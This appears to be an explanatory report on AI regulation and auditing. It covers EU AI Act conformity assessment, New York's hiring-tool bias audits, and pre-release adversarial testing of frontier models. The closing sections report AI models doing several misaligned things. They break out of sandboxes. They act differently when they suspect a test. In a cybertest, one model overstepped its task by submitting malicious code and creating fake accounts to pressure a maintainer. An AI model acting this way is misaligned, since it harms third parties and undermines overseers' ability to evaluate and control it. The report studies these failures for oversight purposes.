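A supermarket chain that buys the finished ranking program is a deployer and has fewer duties, which are listed in Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the program, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the program presents a serious risk. It must tell applicants that it is using the program to rank them. Before using the program to rank existing staff, it must tell them and their representatives.

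Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before first use (Article 27). This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A city council using the same program as the supermarket to hire clerks would therefore have to do the assessment, though the supermarket does not. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is exempt.

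The council has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the program
- which groups the program is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it, and what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The council then sends the results to the national supervisor on a standard form, but does not have to wait for an answer. Article 27 does not require a named official to accept the remaining risk, whereas the US memorandum requires someone to sign. A council that finds a serious danger of discrimination can record it, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead, although discrimination law still applies.

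The assessment may still be useful because it covers the place where people will use the program, which the developer may know little about. For example, a council might find that most of its applicants for cleaning jobs send handwritten forms that the program reads badly. But there is little reason to exempt the supermarket, which may reject far more people than the council.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

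Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most of these duties. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisors and arrangements for conformity assessment. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. A company can write a risk procedure without an official standard, but may have to rewrite the procedure when the standard is published.

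The delay also enlarges an exemption for existing systems. If the invented company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design (Article 111). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the ranking fairer.

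A developer that claims an exemption for a listed system no longer has to summarize its reasons when it registers the system. The public will see which exemption the developer claimed, but not why it thought the exemption applied. Even a two-sentence explanation can help outsiders spot a doubtful classification, as the US agencies' inventories showed. Supervisors can still ask for the full assessment.

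Other changes reduce overlap and paperwork. Machinery moves out of the Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small businesses may now use simplified technical documentation.

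### Standards and notified bodies

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

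The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in July (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). It entered into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Its legal effect is not entirely clear, because Article 40 grants the presumption for requirements such as those on data, oversight and accuracy, while the duty to have a quality system is in Article 17, in a different part of the Act. A developer that follows the standard will still have a strong argument that it has met that duty.

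Quality management is also the easiest part to standardise, because it concerns procedures rather than how well a system works. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May.

To speed up delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that these could skip the final vote if the consultation on the draft was positive. The drafters will then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore gain legal force with faults that commenters have already pointed out. The Commission can still refuse to list it, and can write its own specifications if standards are late or inadequate (Article 41).

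The lack of official standards affects biometric developers most. The hiring company may assess its own system with or without them, but a biometric developer may do so only if it fully applies official standards or specifications. Until these exist for the main requirements, every developer of a biometric system in point 1 will need an outside assessment.

Member states are still setting up the system for approving the bodies that would do this work. A national authority checks a body's competence and independence. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no accreditation certificate. The Omnibus lets a body that also assesses products such as medical devices submit a single application where the product law provides for one. It also introduces codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess, so a body could be approved for systems that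 process images but not for those that process text.

Existing product assessors may assess AI in the products they already cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the product rules take effect. If many apply only in the last month, medical device companies could face a queue just as they need certificates.

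### Self-assessment and the PIP scandal

Letting most developers assess themselves makes practical sense. The hiring company knows its program better than a visiting assessor would, and few outsiders have experience in testing such software. A small company would have to pay for an outside assessment, might wait months for it, and would need another after each substantial modification. The shortage of notified bodies would be much worse if every Annex III system needed one. Developers also face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking their main duties, and EU product liability law gives them another reason to be careful.

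But the company chooses the data, sets the pass mark, runs the test, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and profits from the sale. It could abuse this arrangement or make an honest mistake. Epic's tests of its first sepsis model used a definition of sepsis that made the model look better than it was, though the tests were not fraudulent. The hiring company could make a similar mistake by counting applicants as "suitable" if managers had hired them in the past. The program would then score well for repeating the managers' prejudices.

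A competent notified body might question that definition, but an earlier case under EU product law shows the risk of relying on one. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and the implants carried the CE mark. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent the company's founder to prison.

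TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the switch. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

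The EU's 2017 medical device law therefore requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and gives notified bodies access to developers' premises, but does not mention unannounced visits. It allows extra tests during an audit but does not require them. An AI developer could show the notified body one version and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel, and software is far easier to replace than silicone. A notified body could catch this by buying access under another name and running its own test cases on the product customers use.

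The PIP case shows that an outside assessor who looks mainly at procedures and announces every visit can miss a dangerous product for years. It is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it does not show how often notified bodies catch honest mistakes. For hiring software, random checks by a public supervisor might achieve more than a compulsory certificate. They would cost less than assessing every system, and the developer would not choose the inspector.

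The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed uses without new legislation from Parliament and the Council (Article 43(6)). It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It cannot yet judge how well self-assessment works, because developers have not had to sign declarations, nor supervisors to check them. Nobody knows yet how many developers will claim exemptions, how many declarations will be wrong, or how often notified bodies will refuse certificates.

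Biometric systems may eventually allow a comparison, since developers that apply the official standards can either assess their own systems or use an outside body. The comparison will be imperfect because careful developers may be more likely to choose an outside body. Supervisors could learn more by taking a random sample of registered hiring programs, repeating the developers' tests on new job applications, and publishing how often the programs match their declared accuracy.

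## External audit: New York City's law on hiring tools

Under the AI Act, companies that sell hiring software will be able to assess it themselves. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) instead bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias by race and sex within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

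### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend applicants for a job or promotion. It applies at every stage, including the first sift of CVs. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law does not cover software that searches for people who have not applied.

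The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Before using a covered tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. At least ten business days beforehand, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

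Auditors are not independent if they helped to build, sell or use the tool, if they work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or if they have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. The client picks the auditor, as with the EU's notified bodies, and the client can be the vendor of the tool. The employer is still responsible for making sure the audit was done.

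The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They note that the law does not make clear whether violations multiply with the number of tools, applicants or job postings.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

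impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This is the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls "merely a rule of thumb". To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to pass at least 80 women.

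Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The combined groups can be very small. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had passed one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some erratic ratios but hides how the tool treats the smallest groups. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exemption removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous people.

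The law sets no pass mark. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The city confirms in its published answers to employers that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 for a tool and keep using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figure could help an applicant sue.

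### What the ratio cannot show

A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large audit but be useless for finding good workers. A ratio of 0.60 does not prove that a tool is unfair. If a driving job requires a licence that female applicants are less likely to hold, a careful human would also pass a smaller share of the women. An auditor could learn more by comparing the tool's scores with how well people later did the job, much as bank validators compare predicted and actual defaults. The law does not require this comparison, or any test for bias by age or disability.

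When a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and these are 40 men and 10 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25, but the required calculation would not show this difference.

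An audit may also pool data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example appears to merge all such data, and recommends a separate ratio for each position. Invented figures for two jobs show why this matters:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |
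| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 132 of 400 (33%) | 1.10 |

The tool favours men for both jobs, but women appear to have a slight advantage in the pooled figures because most of them applied for Job A, which was easier to get.

### How many employers complied

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. Wright and colleagues had drawn the employers at random from a list consisting mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

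Employers in the sample had posted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law does not cover how it uses one. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices by email or post, and the students would not have received those without applying for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

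Employers have this freedom because coverage depends on how they use the tool. Suppose two companies buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 40% and years of experience 20%. The score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the company can treat the program as outside the law. The second company gives the score 45% and the recruiter's rating 35%, so it must obtain an audit. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge an employer's decision about coverage. US agencies have similar discretion when they decide whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, but they must publish a list of their AI uses.

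Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One used AI hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Other employers made the same choice, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helps applicants, because the recruiters who replace the software may also be biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

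### What the published audits left out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.80. But Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a companion study in 2024, and Wright and colleagues report that these auditors thought many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market fell below 0.80. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it.

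The auditors' impressions are consistent with employers' incentives, although they are not a survey of the market. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. At least one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80, although the researchers could not find out why.

More audits had appeared by November 2024, when Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues finished collecting all they could find for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This result differs less from the earlier count than it appears to, because a single audit can contain twenty or more ratios, and one ratio below 0.80 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

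Missing data made even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.80, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.67; if it passed them, the ratio would be 1.00. Using a similar worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the true ratio could be below 0.80 for 70% of the ratios reported. The share fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an audit meant to detect bias.

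An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applicants. This is reasonable for a new tool if the data resemble real applications, but the city sets no standard for test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

Pooling data across employers made other reports hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results matched so closely that Gerchick and colleagues think they came from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share an audit if each one that has already used the tool contributes its own data. But someone applying to JetBlue could not tell from the report how the tool had treated JetBlue's applicants.

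### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mostly on complaints, but few people complained. This is unsurprising, because applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, and the complaint system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, most never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. These details come from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

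DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it gave no information about employers that had published nothing.

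The Comptroller concluded that the law lets DCWP look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no such power, and employers may have read it the same way. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. This is a weak defence, since an agency that mostly waits for complaints, and loses many of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

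DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year and get technical help from the city's technology office. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

The City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*). In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services (Hoodline, 2026). A better complaints office would help people who already suspect that a tool treated them unfairly. To find unfair treatment that people don't suspect, the city could require large employers to list the hiring software they use and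 explain why they consider any tool exempt. DCWP could then check a random sample of those explanations.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest experiment on who should choose and pay auditors concerns factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

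The system had several formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. Half kept the old system and half, chosen at random, had a new one:

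- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

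Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, whereas the engineers found 59%. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better firms.

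The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but often did so, or threatened to, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The plants got all the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reports of pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

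### How far the result applies to AI

Bias auditors in New York face the same conflict of interest as auditors in Gujarat did under the old system. A vendor can choose an auditor known for mild reports and replace one who writes a harsh report. Outside reviewers of the most capable general-purpose models can face the same conflict when the developer chooses its own reviewers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove much of this pressure. Employers could finance the fund through a fee for each covered tool.

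Back-checks could be easier for hiring software than for factory pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same records and should get the same answer. If the employer has already removed an unfavorable month of applications, however, both auditors will get the same wrong figure. To catch such a removal, the second auditor would need to draw a sample directly from the hiring system.

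Assigning auditors for one year at a time might work less well for a complicated AI system, because a new auditor could spend months learning how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to understand a client.

A larger difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator willing to enforce it. Accurate reports led to cleaner plants because the worst polluters feared closure. In New York, an accurately reported ratio of 0.60 does not violate Local Law 144, so better auditing might make reports more accurate without leading employers to change many tools. Fear of lawsuits could lead some employers to fix a biased tool, but it could also lead them to keep the audit secret.

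Better auditors would also not help with employers that never publish an audit. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in the first year, and the new system did not clearly change that share. New York would therefore have to settle which employers the law covers before changing how they choose auditors could help much.

### False assurance

An audit can do harm if people take it to prove more than it does. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said it required companies to show that their software was free from bias. One vendor later claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another published a dashboard with every result in green, although its audit used only test data. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even where it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

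An applicant who sees that a tool "passed" its audit may decide not to request a human review, and an employer who sees the same result may skip its own tests. In either case, the audit could leave people worse off than no audit would.

Many auditors accept part of this criticism but blame the law's minimum requirements. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and the ratio itself. Their company, Eticas.ai, makes software for complying with the law, so they are criticising rules that bring them business. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A careful auditor can do much more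 than the law requires, but has to compete with auditors who charge less for doing only the minimum.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors argue for checking a system against a fuller set of criteria stated in advance, rather than only calculating the ratio. Readers could then see what "passed" meant. Even a limited audit produces public figures, and without them Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the missing data or the random scores.

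That defence is persuasive for an audit that states its limits clearly, but not for one that approves a tool based on invented applicants. The city could require every summary to begin with what the auditor did not test. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send audits to a public archive and keep old ones online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

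### Certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies may also advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system for AI, which consists of its policies, the people responsible, and its procedures for assessing risks, monitoring systems and correcting mistakes. The company chooses and pays the certification body, whose assessors read its documents, interview staff and check examples of their work. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

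An audit under Local Law 144 measures the results of a particular tool, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy or impact ratio. If the 60-person company that sells a CV-ranking program obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the assessors may have confirmed that it has a procedure for testing bias, someone responsible for the tests and managers who discuss the results. The company could still be certified if the program had an impact ratio of 0.60, provided it had recorded the problem and was working on it.

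Certification can reveal weaknesses that a yearly ratio would miss, such as a company updating its program every month without retesting it. It also applies to tools too new to have much data. But as the PIP scandal showed, an approved management system does not guarantee a safe product. An employer considering the program should ask for test results on the version it would use and check which parts of the developer's business the certificate covers, because a developer can have one department certified and build the program in another.

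## Adversarial testing before a frontier model is released

Adversarial testers look for the worst behaviour they can get from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model could answer almost every request harmlessly and still be dangerous if a few people could get it to help them build a weapon. Averages are therefore less useful here than in a bias audit under New York's law, which measures how a hiring tool treats applicants on average.

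Suppose a developer samples 10,000 ordinary conversations and finds harmful advice in two of them. This 0.02% rate is a good estimate for ordinary users, but it reveals little about someone who spends a week trying to get such advice, because hardly anyone in the sample was trying. An adversarial tester who finds a reliable way to get it shows that the flaw exists, but can't tell how many users will find it.

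### How a campaign works

Adversarial testing starts with threat scenarios, which describe who might misuse the model or how it might cause harm by itself. In one, a criminal with little training wants help breaking into a hospital's computers. In another, an AI agent deletes another team's files to finish its task. Each scenario must be specific enough for testers to know when they have succeeded.

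The developer then chooses the testers. A biologist or a security specialist can judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Automated search, in which another AI model writes and revises thousands of attempts, tests far more cases but may miss things an expert would notice. OpenAI uses AI agents that search for misbehaviour, as well as fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

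Testers also need the right level of access. Those who have only the public version face the same obstacles as a real attacker, while those given a version without safeguards can learn what the model could do if someone got past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a variant with reduced safety training, which the company used to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Some testers can read the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

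Next, the testers score each finding by how much harm it could do, since a rude reply matters less than complete instructions for an attack. Engineers retrain the model or add filters that catch dangerous requests. The testers then repeat the attacks that worked and try new ones, because a fix may block only the wording they used before. They also check that the model still answers legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about poisons.

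Finally, the developer compares the results with a release threshold. A threshold might require that no specialist can get a complete answer in any of the gravest scenarios within 50 hours. The developer should set the threshold before the tests, because otherwise it could adjust the standard to fit the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of Anthropic's latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company has not made clear what score in its biology trial would have crossed the next threshold.

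### What a clean result proves

The invented bank's language model could read 300 statements without a mistake and still misread 1% of statements in use. The same limit applies to attacks. After 300 independent attempts without a success, testers can be 95% confident only that attacks succeed no more than about 1% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

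Even low rates matter once a model has many users. If it fails on 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The same model would have a 74% chance of completing the 300-attempt test without a failure.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from each refusal. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after every ten attempts. The attacker then has a 42% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed at 0.1%. An attacker who finds a reliable method can also share it, so others may succeed on their first try.

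A test can also be smaller than it looks. The 300 attempts might be 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and up to 26% of similar ideas could still work.

### A public contest in November 2026

Developers can get more varied attacks by opening testing to the public. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, has run 19 public contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Its Hazard Hunt ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got models to break their rules 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Gray Swan hides the models' names during its contests, so a model's reputation should not affect how hard people attack it.

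OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed on 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at all. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages, and if every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent just 100 would have succeeded at least once. Many people probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain part of the gap. Skill probably explains much of the rest, since the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. A developer that tests a model with ten unskilled people could easily find nothing, and the contest's average success rate understates what its best participants could do.

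The total does not measure how much harm the answers could have caused. A contest is a good way to find many weaknesses quickly, but specialists still have to decide which of them would help a real attacker.

### The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is for general use and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards are looser. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model usually answers it.

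Anthropic did much of the testing itself. Its system card covers tests involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Other tests were for cheating, dishonesty and escapes from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and METR, an independent evaluator, also tested the model.

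METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In the biology trial, teams worked with the model on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and a separate one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new or important. The company concluded that the model had not reached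 its second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons, and Mowshowitz agreed.

The participants' opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teams working without the model. People who have just used a helpful tool may underestimate what they could have done with a search engine and a colleague.

The table compares Mythos 5.2 with earlier Anthropic models. The cybersecurity scores come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the last row comes from cheema's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

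| Measure | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on cybersecurity scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 76.3% | Opus 5.5: 67.6%; Mythos 5.1: 61.7% | Anthropic |
| Score for rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | Opus 5.5: 81.3%; Mythos 5.1: 78.3% | Anthropic |
| Estimated working days to reproduce the trial reports without the model | 15 | Opus 5.5: 8.4 | Mowshowitz |
| Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 3.1% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% | Help Net Security |
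| Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% | cheema |

The first three rows measure what the model can do. A model that scores higher on them is more useful to a security team and more dangerous if a criminal gets past the safeguards. The sandbox test measures how the model tends to behave, and Mythos 5.2 behaved much better on it than Mythos 5 but about the same as Opus 5.5.

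Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model pursuing ends its developers did not intend), the same rating it had given Opus 5.5 in September. Test results are only part of the company's case. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August for earlier models, also relies on experience with previous models and on monitoring, code reviews and sandboxes that could stop a misbehaving model. Anthropic lists several limits of that case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

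### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI could not check the previous Mythos model for this before its release because Anthropic kept that model out of the institute's testing, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

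Good behaviour in tests is much harder to interpret if the model may have suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, testers can normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs and behaved well only for that reason, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. At the same confidence level, 40 clean runs are consistent with a misbehaviour rate as high as 7%.

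That is a pessimistic reading of the 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and less capable model, that awareness of tests was rising but had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

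Suspicion can make a model behave worse, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

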